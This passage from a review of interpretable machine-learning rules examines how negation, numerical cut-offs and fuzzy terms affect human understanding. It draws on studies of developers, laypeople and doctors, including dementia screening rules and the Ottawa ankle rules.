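In the second part, every developer saw seven conditions with two variables. Most of the conditions formed equivalent pairs under De Morgan's laws, two rules of logic for moving a "not" in or out of brackets. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B", and "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B".

| Condition | Number of "nots" | Result |
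|---|---|---|
| A and B, which came out false | 0 | Fastest of the seven |
| not (A and B), against not A or not B | 1 against 2 | No difference (p = 0.59) |
| not (A or B), against not A and not B | 1 against 2 | "Not (A or B)" slightly slower, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |
| not (not A and not B), against not not A or not not B | 3 against 4 | Slowest of the seven, and slower with 3 "nots" than with 4 (p = 0.002) |

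The number of "nots" is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty. A single "not" in front of a bracket reverses everything inside it, and was about as hard for the developers as two "nots" on separate variables.

The conditions with double negatives were also the only ones that caused more than a handful of errors. Few people would write "not not A", but a rule learner can produce something similar when it negates a column with a negative name, such as "uninsured" or "non-smoker". Renaming the column before training avoids this without reducing accuracy.

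Developers were much faster with the plain condition "A and B", which was false and sent them to the "else" branch, than with its opposite, "not (A and B)", which was true. With its two branches swapped, the plain version would do the same job as the negated one. It was also the only one of the seven conditions that was false, but the missing "not" is the likelier reason for the difference, because false conditions took no longer overall than true ones in the first part of the experiment. Baron and colleagues advise programmers to remove a "not" by swapping the two branches wherever they can. The result covers only one "else" after one short condition, so it is not evidence that people find the default of a rule set easy, since a default can stand for a dozen combinations of failed conditions.

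Some software already rewords its rules in this way. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024) includes a procedure that moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single condition, and cancels double negatives. Judging by the developers' times, readers will benefit more from cancelling double negatives than from moving each "not".

### "None of" in driving, triage and a game

Programmers are used to reading "not" in front of a bracket, but other people may find it harder. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) recruited 25 people at MIT, aged 19 to 66, who on average rated their familiarity with logic slightly above the middle of the scale. Each answered 60 questions in about an hour. Each question showed a situation and a statement of when a computer-controlled agent takes a certain action, and the participant decided whether the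 agent would take that action in the situation shown. The agents drove on a motorway, sorted casualties by urgency, or played chopsticks, a children's game of adding up fingers. The researchers made some agents behave badly so that participants had to read the statement instead of relying on common sense.

The researchers translated the statements into eight logical forms. One was a list of alternatives, each made of conditions joined by "and". This form amounts to a rule set with a single conclusion. Another was a list of requirements, each made of conditions joined by "or". Others nested one list inside another or worked like a decision tree. Three forms put a negation in front of whole groups of conditions, which people read as "none of" or "not all of".

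Participants were right 93% of the time and took 32.5 seconds on average. The table gives p-values for the properties most relevant to rule sets.

| Property | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (driving, triage or game) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Size of the statement | 0.946 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Negation in front of groups | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
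| Alternatives joined by "and", as in a rule set | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |

Larger statements slowed people down without making them less accurate, as in the alien experiments of 2019. Writing statements as rule sets gave no advantage, although researchers often assume that this form is the most readable. Negation in front of groups predicted errors, but the evidence was weak, because the full analysis contains 24 tests and we would expect about one result this strong by chance.

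The interviews afterwards are more persuasive. When the researchers asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" and only one named "not both of". The researchers had expected "none of" to be easier, because English has the word "nor" but no single word for "not both". A theory that Khemlani (2014) describes in *New paper on compound negation in Acta Psychologica* also suggests that "none of" should be easier. Under this theory, difficulty depends on how many possibilities a person has to imagine, and "neither A nor B" leaves one while "not both" leaves three.

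The task may explain why the participants disagreed. They were checking a given situation, and to confirm "none of" they had to check that every item was absent, whereas one missing item was enough to confirm "not all of". The developers' slightly longer times for "not (A or B)" are consistent with this explanation, although that difference was not significant.

The study is less informative about R2 and R3, because their "nots" apply to single conditions. Any of the eight forms could contain negated conditions, which the researchers worded naturally, as in "a vehicle is not to my left". The analysis did not count these.

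### Why learners use negation anyway

Negation lets a learner remove exceptions from a rule that is nearly right. Suppose a rule assigns every article containing "orbit" to astronomy, which wrongly includes medical articles about the eye socket. If the word "eye" appears in those medical articles but not in the astronomy ones, adding "does not contain 'eye'" removes the mistakes and keeps every correct article.

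*Rule Learning with Negation for Text Classification* describes a covering learner that can include negated words in its rules, requiring that a word be absent. Adding a column for the absence of every word would double an already huge number of columns, so the learner considers negating a word only if it appears in documents that the current rule gets wrong and in none that it gets right. The learner was tested on two collections of newsgroup messages and one of Reuters news stories. Its average F1 score was 88.8 when it could choose between plain and negated words at each step, and 87.2 with plain words only. Most of the gain came from the Reuters stories, where the score rose from 89.1 to 92.4. On the newsgroup messages it rose by a point or less.

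When the learner could extend its rules only with negated words, the average fell to 82.6, the worst of the eight strategies Chua and Coenen tried. Each resulting rule required one word and excluded several others, and these rules matched many articles from the wrong classes.

Leaving negation out can also distort a rule. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) tested this on artificial data with known rules, such as one that required x4, the absence of x3, and either x1 or x2. A learner that could use negation recovered this rule exactly, while one that could not returned three simpler rules. One of these was just "x2", which is wrong about every case that has x2 but lacks x4.

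Readers do not always accept a negated condition as a reason, even if it improves the score. In *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022) asked nine native English speakers to judge explanations of why a computer had classified a review as positive or negative. One method used missing words, explaining a positive verdict by the presence of "amazing" and the absence of "went", "seeing" and "did". Individual participants called between 6% and 98% of this method's explanations good. The participant at 6% rejected most explanations with a "not" because they seldom based decisions on a word's absence.

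Lee and colleagues conclude that people differ in how they feel about negation. They may, but participants disagreed even more about another method that used no negation. Its ratings ranged from 18% to 80%, and it scored lower on the paper's measure of agreement. The missing words were also poor reasons in themselves, since whether a review contains "went" has little to do with its tone.

### Rewriting the medical rules

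Wason's participants turned "not odd" into "even" in their heads. A developer can do the same for readers by naming the opposite category:

- R2: if glucose is over 127.5 and age is over 28.5 and the patient is sedentary, then high risk.
- R3: if BMI is over 41.2 and the patient is untreated, then high risk.

This works because both features have only two values. The new words still need checking against the data. If the original column recorded whether patients exercise every week, somebody who walks to work but does no sport might count as inactive without being sedentary. "Untreated" also keeps a negative in its prefix. Baron and colleagues were preparing an experiment on negatives inside names, such as "not_done" in place of "more_work", but their 2024 results do not cover such names.

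Features with many values are harder to reword. Suppose the data record treatment as none, diet, tablets or insulin, and R3 requires "not on insulin". No everyday word covers the other three categories, so removing the "not" would turn R3 into three rules, with six conditions in total instead of two. At the rate of the later alien experiments, the two extra rules would take about two seconds to read. Nobody has measured how long a doctor would take to process the "not", so we can't say which version is quicker. The two versions would also stop being equivalent if the hospital started offering a new drug, because patients taking it would be "not on insulin" but in none of the three listed categories.

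Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Federated Learning*, remove "not" from their learned rules. They argue that "medium (9–16 in)" describes a bird more intuitively than "not very small (3–5 in)". The first phrase is probably more intuitive, but it covers fewer birds, because "not very small" also includes large and very large ones, so the change alters the rule as well as its wording. Zhang and Yu did not test either version on readers, and when they compared their method with an earlier one that used negation, they removed the negation from that one too. Their results therefore do not show how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

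A developer can also move a negation into the order of the rules. The following list gives the same answers as the original rule set, but R2's "not" has gone:

- If glucose is over 154.5 and BMI is over 29.85, then high risk.
- Else if BMI is over 41.2 and the patient is untreated, then high risk.
- Else if the patient is physically active, then low risk.
- Else if glucose is over 127.5 and age is over 28.5, then high risk.
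- Else: low risk.

The developers worked quickly with "else", which suggests that this version could be quick to apply to one patient. It would probably be worse for someone who wants to know which patients are at high risk, because the fourth rule no longer states that they must be inactive. In the Stanford experiment on rule lists, students often left out such unstated conditions.

### The missing test on experts

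No published experiment appears to vary only negation in learned rules and test the result on experts in the subject. The developers were experts in code, and the people at MIT judged unfamiliar agents. The reviews that Lee and colleagues used required no special knowledge, and the explanations differed in much more than their use of negation.

Real learned rules can contain a lot of negation. In *ESC-Rules*, Glauer, West and colleagues (2022) learned rules from trials of programmes to help people stop smoking. One rule lowers a programme's predicted success if the programme meets two plain conditions and three negated ones. The negated conditions are that the programme does not include action planning, is not "somatic" (a category that covers all drug treatments), and does not have a share of women of 35% or less. A developer could reword the last condition exactly as "more than 35% women",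 but rewording the other two would require a name for programmes without action planning and another for programmes without somatic treatment. Glauer and colleagues intended the rules for health practitioners and policy-makers, but left the question of how well these experts understand negated features to future work.

A simple, direct test would be to give doctors and laypeople the medical rule set, either with its two "nots" or with "sedentary" and "untreated" instead. Both groups would apply it to the same patients and later describe from memory who is at high risk. If "not under treatment" slowed the doctors less than the laypeople, while "not physically active" slowed both equally, Wason's explanation would hold for rules as well as for sentences. Developers could then keep a "not" where it contradicts what a doctor would assume, and reword the other negations.

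## Reading and remembering numerical cut-offs

Rewording "not physically active" as "sedentary" removes a negation from R2 but leaves its two cut-offs. The medical rules in the first section contain five cut-offs: 127.5 and 154.5 for glucose, 29.85 and 41.2 for BMI, and 28.5 for age.

### Eighteen regions from five numbers

Two cut-offs divide a feature into three ranges and one cut-off divides it into two, so the five numbers divide patients into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 regions. In 4 of these regions everyone gets "high risk", and in 7 everyone gets "low risk". In the other 7, the answer depends on physical activity, treatment or both. The example patient, aged 45 with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 31, is in a region where the answer depends on physical activity.

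If glucose, BMI and age were yes/no features, there would be only 8 regions. A third cut-off on glucose would raise the number from 18 to 24. The extra regions matter mainly to a reader who wants to know how the model treats patients in general.

To apply the rules, a reader compares each of the patient's values with a cut-off. Comparing 140 with 127.5 is easy when both numbers are in view. Telling apart two cut-offs on the same feature is harder, especially from memory. A reader who used R1's glucose cut-off of 154.5 in R2 would wrongly put the example patient at low risk.

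Someone who has to approve the rules must also judge whether a cut-off is meaningful. A BMI of 30 is the usual threshold for obesity, so 29.85 could be that threshold shifted slightly by the training data, or it could be close to 30 by coincidence. Nobody can tell which from the rule alone. The first digit may also mislead people. In two experiments by Kayton and colleagues (2022), people who marked numbers on a line placed numbers like 299 too far below numbers like 302, even when they got feedback on their accuracy. If the same happens with rules, a BMI of 30.1 will seem well above 29.85, although the difference is only 0.25.

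People can remember one number well if it concerns them. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a systematic review, reports that 87% of people in three studies could repeat their own risk estimate exactly, immediately after receiving it. In one of the studies, however, only 17% of those who remembered the figure believed that their risk was within half a percentage point of it. A reader of the medical rules has to remember five numbers, none of them personal, and Cowan estimates that working memory holds only three or four items.

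### Wine, mushrooms and trees of cut-offs

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well people use cut-offs with and without the numbers in front of them. They trained one small neural network to predict the quality of wine from its chemistry, and another to predict whether a mushroom is edible. They explained each network in two ways. The "rules" were a decision tree with a cut-off at each test. With the "weights", people multiplied each feature by a given number and added up the results, and the sign of the total gave the answer. Participants saw the two classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

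The team first asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted the network's answers. With the tree in view, students followed it from the top and compared one value at each step. Without it, they tried to recall the first feature and its cut-off, then the next. One student remembered that the tree compared alcohol with 11 and, further down, with 9.8. Another realised afterwards, "I compared it with 0.56, but I should compare with 0.72". The 0.56 was probably a real cut-off used in the wrong place, because someone else reading from a tree compared the wine's vinegar taint with the same number. Another student sometimes forgot which features the tree tested.

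Students with the weights didn't have to remember as much. Several ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction of an effect, such as that high alcohol pointed to Type 2.

The team recruited 340 people through Prolific for the main study. Each person saw the tree, the weights or a random mixture of the two, and answered 40 forward simulation questions and 40 counterfactual ones. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, but 340 people answering 80 questions each makes 27,200.) The explanation was visible for some questions and hidden for others. Another 300 recruits failed the screening questions, so the results describe people who could already read the displays.

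In forward simulation, people who could see the tree predicted the network's answer correctly for 74.8% of the wines and 78.7% of the mushrooms. People who had to remember the tree were right 63.9% of the time on both. People who had to remember the weights did not do significantly worse than those who could see them, and they were right on 72.3% of the wines, well above the 63.9% for the remembered tree. But when people could see the explanation, the tree worked much better than the weights for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%).

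A person who guessed would score 50%, and one who read the tree perfectly would score 90%, because the tree agreed with the network in 90% of cases. People with the tree in view got 62% of the way from guessing to perfect reading for wine and 72% for mushrooms. From memory, they got 35% of the way. The 35% may overstate how much of the tree they remembered, because they saw the network's answer after every question and could learn from it.

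In the counterfactual questions, people had to change one feature by as little as possible to switch the network's answer. For wine, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with the tree and 43.6% with the weights. People with the tree made smaller changes, probably because they stopped just past a cut-off. But the tree only approximated the network, whose answer often switched at a different value, so crossing a cut-off in the tree was not always enough. The low score is therefore poor evidence that people misuse cut-offs. A learned rule set does not have this mismatch, because its rules are the model.

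### A simulation of how people confuse cut-offs

To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of a reader. It stores each cut-off as a separate item in memory, labelled with its feature and its place in the tree. When the simulated reader needs a cut-off, each item gets a score called its activation:

activation = ln(sum of 1/√t over past uses) − mismatches + noise

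Here t is the time since each past use, and the mismatches are the labels that differ from what the reader is looking for. The reader remembers the item with the highest activation, or nothing if that activation is below a threshold.

The medical rules provide an example, with the rule number in place of the position in the tree. Suppose that a reader working from memory needs R2's glucose cut-off, which they have used only once, 100 seconds ago. They have used R1's glucose cut-off 25, 100 and 400 seconds ago, because they check R1 first for every patient. Suppose also that they used R1's BMI cut-off at the same three times, so that the table shows the effect of the labels. The table omits the noise.

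| Item in memory | From past uses | Mismatches | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, glucose: 127.5 | ln(0.10) = −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| R1, glucose: 154.5 | ln(0.35) = −1.05 | 1 (rule) | −2.05 |
| R1, BMI: 29.85 | ln(0.35) = −1.05 | 2 (rule and feature) | −3.05 |

The wrong glucose cut-off, 154.5, has the highest activation, so the reader recalls it, decides that the example patient's glucose of 140 is too low for R2, and answers "low risk". The reader is less likely to recall the BMI cut-off by mistake because it differs in both labels. Under this theory, a second cut-off on a feature that the rules already test is harder to remember correctly than a first cut-off on a new feature, although a penalty on size counts each as one condition.

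The simulation also makes near-misses difficult. It measures the evidence for a decision by the distance between the patient's value and the cut-off. For a single test, the chance of a correct comparison is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × distance))

where k is higher for readers who make more effort and lower for those whose judgments are noisier. If k is 0.2, a reader has a 92% chance of correctly judging that a glucose of 140 is over 127.5, but only a 52% chance with a glucose of 128. The simulation takes longer over close comparisons too.

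Few people would be so unsure about 128 and 127.5 if they saw both numbers on paper. The formula is more believable for people who remember a cut-off only roughly, or who judge by eye from the bars the study displayed beside each value. Another weakness is that the simulation adds up the distances along the whole path, so a patient far above the age cut-off would count as an easy case even with a glucose of 128, although R2 requires both tests to succeed.

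Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, the simulation's accuracy in forward simulation correlated at 0.91 with the participants' accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because the team had adjusted three settings for each participant to fit the same answers. For people who used the tree on mushrooms, a simpler simulation that followed the tree and sometimes guessed did slightly better after accounting for the number of settings. The theory explains well why the student confused 0.56 with 0.72, but the overall fit does not show how often people make that mistake.

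### Numerical and two-valued features

Rawshan and colleagues did not compare trees with numerical tests to trees of the same size without them. People who became less accurate when they could no longer see the tree may have forgotten the order of the tests or where each branch led, and they could have forgotten these just as easily in a tree without numerical tests.

Tree size had no significant effect either. The smaller trees were two tests deep, with at most three tests in total, and the larger ones were three deep, with at most seven. If people mainly struggled to keep cut-offs apart, the larger trees should have been harder to remember. But their longest path had only one more test, and the team required just 20 people per group, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

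Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared numerical features with two-valued ones. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify somebody as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Three features were numerical (units of alcohol, body weight and length of the drinking period) and two were two-valued (sex, and a full or empty stomach). People practised on 40 cases, seeing the app's answer after each one, and then judged 40 new cases without feedback. Each new question specified which feature to consider.

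In the test, people were more accurate with the two-valued features, although the difference between stomach and units of alcohol was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They improved between practice and test only on the two-valued features. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports three experiments, with 127, 136 and 211 people, in which people understood explanations about categories more easily than those about numbers.

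Warren and colleagues suggest that the variety of values a number can take causes the difficulty, so numbers may not be difficult in themselves. In the 2022 materials, people did better with units of alcohol, which took only 4 different values, than with weight, which took 36, or the drinking period, which took 60. If variety is the cause, people might find "number of previous heart attacks over 1" nearly as easy as "smoker".

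However, the app calculated its answers from a formula that combined all five features, so no feature had a fixed cut-off. Four units could put one person over the limit but not another. People who received no explanation also did better with the two-valued features, so the numbers in the explanations did not cause the difference. The result makes it more likely that cut-offs add difficulty, but it does not show how much harder "BMI is over 29.85" is than a plain condition in the same rule.

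### Rounding the numbers

The simplest remedy is to round the cut-offs, which can sometimes be done without changing which patients a rule selects. If the data record age in whole years and glucose in whole units, "age over 28.5" selects the same patients as "29 or older", and "glucose over 127.5" the same as "128 or more".

Further rounding changes the prediction only for patients whose values lie between the old cut-off and the new one, so accuracy cannot drop by more than their share of all patients. Suppose a developer rounds R3's BMI cut-off from 41.2 to 40. In an invented sample of 1,000 patients, 8 untreated people have a BMI between the two cut-offs and match no other rule; 3 of them fell ill and 5 stayed well. The rounded rule correctly predicts illness for the 3 but wrongly predicts it for the 5, so accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points.

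Developers can also give the rule learner rounder cut-offs from the start. In *BoolXLLM*, Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang (2026) give a language model the name, description and unit of each feature and ask it for sensible cut-offs, which the rule learner uses to build its rules. On data from a bank's telephone marketing, the usual method had produced the condition that a call lasted over 393 seconds. The language model's cut-off was 400 seconds, which did not reduce predictive power. This is one example from one data set, and the team did not test the rules on readers. A round number can also still be arbitrary, since 400 seconds is 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

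Using the same cut-off in several rules might help more than rounding. If R1 and R2 shared a glucose cut-off, readers would have one number to remember instead of two, and 12 regions instead of 18. A rule learner is more likely to repeat a cut-off when it has fewer to choose from. The published example of *SIRUS* (2019), one such learner, allows about ten for each feature.

The best direct evidence on rounding comes from *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), in which 1,047 people read three short extracts from news stories, each with two important numbers. Some people saw the exact numbers, such as 41,282 applicants to a university, while others saw them rounded to one leading digit, in this case 40,000. Nobody knew in advance that they would have to remember the numbers.

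| Task | Exact numbers | Rounded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a number to within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Estimated a new figure from two of the numbers, to within 10% | 27% | 60% |

The researchers scored everyone against the exact numbers, so people who saw round numbers did better on a number they had never seen than people who had read it. Part of their advantage in estimation came from being more likely to calculate correctly from whatever they remembered.

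Remembering a cut-off to within 10% is not accurate enough. For 127.5, that range runs from 114.75 to 140.25, so a reader who remembered 140 would count as correct but would wrongly decide that the example patient, whose glucose is exactly 140, does not match R2. Rounding to one leading digit would also be too coarse for these rules, since it would turn the two glucose cut-offs into 100 and 200. In a separate survey of 72 people by the same researchers, about 80% found two or three leading digits acceptable in a news report. Two digits would give 130 and 150, which look much more usable in a clinic, but the memory experiment did not test rounding to two digits.

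Rounding may also affect how much people believe a number. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, found that people believed risk estimates more, and remembered them better, when they were whole numbers. If cut-offs work the same way, readers will trust a cut-off of 30 more than one of 29.85 whether or not it classifies patients better, which would be a disadvantage for someone whose job is to question the rules.

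### Words in place of numbers

A developer could avoid numbers and write "glucose is high". The rule is then easier to read, but a cut-off still decides who counts as high. The medical rules would need two words for glucose, perhaps "raised" for values over 127.5 and "high" for values over 154.5. A reader whose patient has a glucose of 150 can't apply either word without looking up its meaning. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues on the layout of rules, every value was already low, medium or high, so nobody had to translate numbers into words.

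Some classifiers use words without any sharp boundary. In a fuzzy rule, a term such as "low" applies to a value by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). When several rules apply to a case, the one that fits to the highest degree gives the answer. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, worked out how many exact rules it takes to reproduce such a classifier. Their example sorts cases into three classes using two features, X1 and X2:

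- If X1 is low, then class 0.
- If X2 is high, then class 1.
- If X1 is high, then class 2.

These rules look very simple, but a case can have a low X1 and a high X2 at once. In this classifier, "X1 is low" applies fully up to 1.12, then gradually less until it stops applying at 4.96. "X2 is high" starts to apply at 1.19 and applies fully from 3.88. An X1 of 3 is therefore low to a degree of 0.51. If X2 is 2, it is high to a degree of 0.30, so the first rule applies more strongly and the answer is class 0. If X2 is 3 instead, it is high to a degree of 0.67, and the answer is class 1.

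The answer changes when X2 reaches about 2.56, a number that appears neither in the rules nor in the definitions of the words. This cut-off also depends on X1. If X1 is 4, which is less clearly low, the cut-off falls to about 1.86. Using words has replaced a fixed cut-off with one that varies with X1, so a reader has to calculate it for each case.

The three rules become six when written out exactly. Two are ordinary, such as "if X1 is under 4.96 and X2 is at most 1.19, then class 0". The other four also require comparing degrees, such as whether X1 is low to a greater degree than X2 is high.

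Larger fuzzy classifiers can expand much more, because each combination of rules that can apply together must be handled separately, and any rule in the combination might determine the class. The upper limit for n fuzzy rules is n × 2^(n−1) exact rules, which is 12 for three rules and 5,120 for ten. In tests on five public data sets, the expansion ranged from none (four rules stayed four) to ten rules becoming 1,024. The largest expansion was on vehicle data, where the ten fuzzy rules classified 55% of the test cases correctly. RIPPER, an ordinary rule learner, reached 68% on the same data with 16 exact rules.

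Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues did not test either version on readers, and the verbal rules may still be better for some purposes. Someone who wants a rough idea of the classifier can see from three short lines that a low X1 points to class 0, which is harder to see in the six exact rules. The verbal version is least useful for a case near a boundary, where the reader needs the numbers to work out which rule wins.

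## How doctors and security analysts judge rules

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online workers, and the researchers often used aliens, invented diseases or anonymous labels to stop outside knowledge from affecting the answers. Professionals bring that knowledge to the rules they judge. For example, R2 in the altered rule list discussed earlier classified inactive patients with glucose over 127.5 as "low risk". A layperson can apply that rule as easily as the original, but a doctor would probably refuse to use it, because inactivity and high glucose both point towards illness.

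Applying a rule, trusting it and finding its errors are different things for experts too. Each of the few studies of professionals measured only some of them.

### Dementia rules that point the wrong way

Doctors often screen for dementia with a short test in which the patient gives the date, remembers an address, says the months backwards and so on. They add up the errors and compare the total with one cut-off. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used a rule learner called FOCL to separate normal from mildly impaired patients. It could use each answer separately, together with age, sex and years of education. One of the lists it learned was:

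- If the patient has more than 5 years of education, cannot give the date and cannot name a nearby street, then normal.
- Else if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to learn the address and is over 86, then normal.
- Else if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, then normal.
- Else: impaired.

Four of the seven conditions point the wrong way. Not knowing the date, for example, counts as evidence that the patient is well.

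Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a learner picks such conditions. Few patients are left when it adds the last condition to a rule, so a lucky guess or a wrong diagnosis can look like a pattern. Several conditions may also score about equally well, and the learner has no information about which of them makes medical sense.

To fix this, they let the user state, for each feature, which direction indicates impairment. FOCL then ignored every condition that pointed the other way, a restriction known as a monotonicity constraint. Over 50 random splits of the data, FOCL was right 90.7% of the time with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which pointed the wrong way. The constrained lists averaged 4.30 conditions, and none pointed the wrong way.

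When the team reversed every constraint, so that old age and wrong answers could count only as signs of health, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. Anyone looking at accuracy alone would hardly have suspected a problem with the rules.

### Direction and length

To test whether the constraints mattered to doctors, Pazzani and colleagues learned 16 pairs of rule lists, with one list in each pair following the constraints and the other learned without them. Each pair came from a different random sample of 200 patients. Two neurologists received the 32 lists in random order, on separate sheets, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. The correlations below show only the strength of each relationship.

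| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with number of wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that each property accounts for. Wrong-way conditions account for 19% of the variation in the first neurologist's ratings and 39% in the second's, while neither measure of length accounts for more than 8%. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim. The second was independent and didn't know the aim, so loyalty to the project can't explain the result.

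However, only two neurologists rated the lists, and they saw only short ones, because all 32 came from a version of FOCL that shortens its output. Without that step, the unconstrained lists averaged 18.63 conditions, 12.13 of which pointed the wrong way. Direction mattered more than length among these short lists, but a long list might still have put the neurologists off even if every condition made sense.

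Giving each condition a sensible direction was not enough to earn high marks either. The second neurologist gave the unconstrained lists an average of 0.25 out of 10, so at least 12 of the 16 scored zero, assuming whole marks. The constrained lists still averaged only 2.38. One constrained list in the paper suggests a possible reason for the low marks. Its last rule classifies anybody with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they did on the test. More education does make dementia less likely, so the condition satisfies the constraint, but a neurologist could reasonably object to a screening rule that ignores the screening test.

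In 2001 the same team published a follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, which added a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. Both studies measured willingness to rely on a rule, but neither measured how well experts found wrong-way conditions, though a neurologist who gave a list a zero had probably noticed one.

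The effect also occurs with linear formulas. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, which describes a project that began in 1998, Pazzani reports that people prefer a formula in which a factor that should help never has a negative weight. He adds that experts distrust models that don't use the tests they are used to, and want a model to stay the same when the data change slightly. Learned cut-offs are unstable in this way, since one new patient with a BMI of 29.87 could move the cut-off of 29.85.

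Accepting rules because they agree with existing knowledge is risky, because that knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. Pazzani and colleagues accept that a wrong-way condition could lead to a discovery, and planned to let the learner use one when no sensible condition was informative enough. Someone also has to decide which direction is sensible, and doctors could disagree about a condition such as "not under treatment" in R3.

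### How well doctors remember the Ottawa ankle rules

Emergency doctors have long used a short rule set that researchers derived from patient data. Ian Stiell and colleagues in Canada developed the Ottawa ankle rules in the early 1990s to avoid needless X-rays, since only about 15% of people who come to hospital with an ankle injury have a significant fracture. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray if at least one of these is true:

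- the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone is tender;
- the back edge or tip of the inner ankle bone is tender;
- the patient could not put weight on the foot after the injury and still cannot take four steps.

A similar part of the rules covers the middle of the foot and uses two other tender spots. Doctors have good reason to trust the rules, which catch 99.4% of fractures according to *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023).

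*Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues, 2004) reports a 2003 survey of Canadian emergency doctors, in which 261 of 376 replied. All but one knew the rules, and 90% of those who knew them said they used them always or most of the time when the rules applied. The survey also asked the doctors to pick out the rules' five components from a list that included five plausible false ones. Only 31% picked exactly the right five.

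That score is strict, because one mistake is enough to fail. If doctors judged each of the ten options independently and were right 89% of the time, about 31% of them would get all ten right, so many of those who failed may have made only one mistake. But recognising a component in a list is easier than recalling it beside a patient. At least 59% of the doctors used the rules regularly and failed the memory test, but some of them may have looked the rules up when needed, so we can't conclude that they applied the rules wrongly.

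When doctors misremember a rule, the type of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. A doctor who adds a false component will order some unnecessary X-rays, but one who forgets a true component may miss a fracture. *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care* (2026) surveyed 74 doctors, 63 of them in family medicine and 9 in emergency medicine. JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, reports that 57% correctly chose tenderness at the back of the outer ankle bone as a reason for an X-ray, but only 32% chose the same sign on the inner bone. A doctor who remembers only the outer bone could send home a patient who can still walk but has a fracture on the inner side.

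These doctors had less emergency experience than the Canadians, and the Canadian survey was probably close to the best case. In the studies that Kharel and colleagues reviewed, 99% of doctors in Canada knew the ankle rules, against a median of 71% across the five studies that measured this. A median of 57% of clinicians said they used the rules most or all of the time. Figures from patients' notes were similar, with 53% mentioning the rules and 59% recording signs that suggested the clinician had used them.

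The ankle rules have few conditions and almost no numbers. Laypeople did worse when they had to remember cut-offs, so a doctor who has to recall "glucose over 127.5" and "BMI over 41.2" will probably do worse than one who has to recall two ankle bones and four steps.

Putting the rule on the screen would remove the need to remember it. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules* (2024) describes a trial in Boston in which doctors and physician assistants followed the ankle rules for 93% of patients when the electronic record displayed reminders, and for 62% without them. The size of the gain is uncertain because the review's table is inconsistent. It lists 258 patients before the reminders and 374 afterwards, but gives the 93% for the group of 258, so one of the labels must be wrong.

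Even doctors who trusted the rules seldom relied on them alone. In the survey by Brehaut and colleagues, 42% said they decided mainly by the rules, another 42% said they also considered a few other factors, and 15% said the rules were one factor among many. The researchers suspect that some of the extra factors were inappropriate. A doctor who looks beyond a rule may catch its mistakes or add new ones, but the survey can't show which happened because it measured only memory and reported use.

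### What to show a doctor about lymphedema risk

Arm lymphedema is swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that predicts a patient's risk of lymphedema with 301 rules, which an algorithm extracted from a group of neural networks. The rules contain numerical conditions, and several can apply to the same patient.

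Umbrico and colleagues argue that such detail is useful mainly to developers, who need the exact conditions to find faults in the model. They think a doctor needs the conditions grouped in a clinically sensible way, so they combine three columns about smoking into one factor and four columns for different kinds of radiotherapy into another. They then score how much each factor contributed to the prediction. For one patient with a predicted risk of 27%, the number of lymph nodes with cancer scored highest, at 100%, followed by the radiotherapy technique at 95%. A BMI of 32.5 scored 85%, and never having smoked scored 77%.

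The team asked 30 people to rate how interpretable and useful they found three displays: the raw rules, a list of factors like this one, and a chart of the same scores. Some were AI experts, and the others came from backgrounds such as medicine, research and care work. Each person saw all three displays for four realistic patients. The list and the chart both scored significantly higher than the raw rules for interpretability and usefulness, and did not differ significantly from each other.

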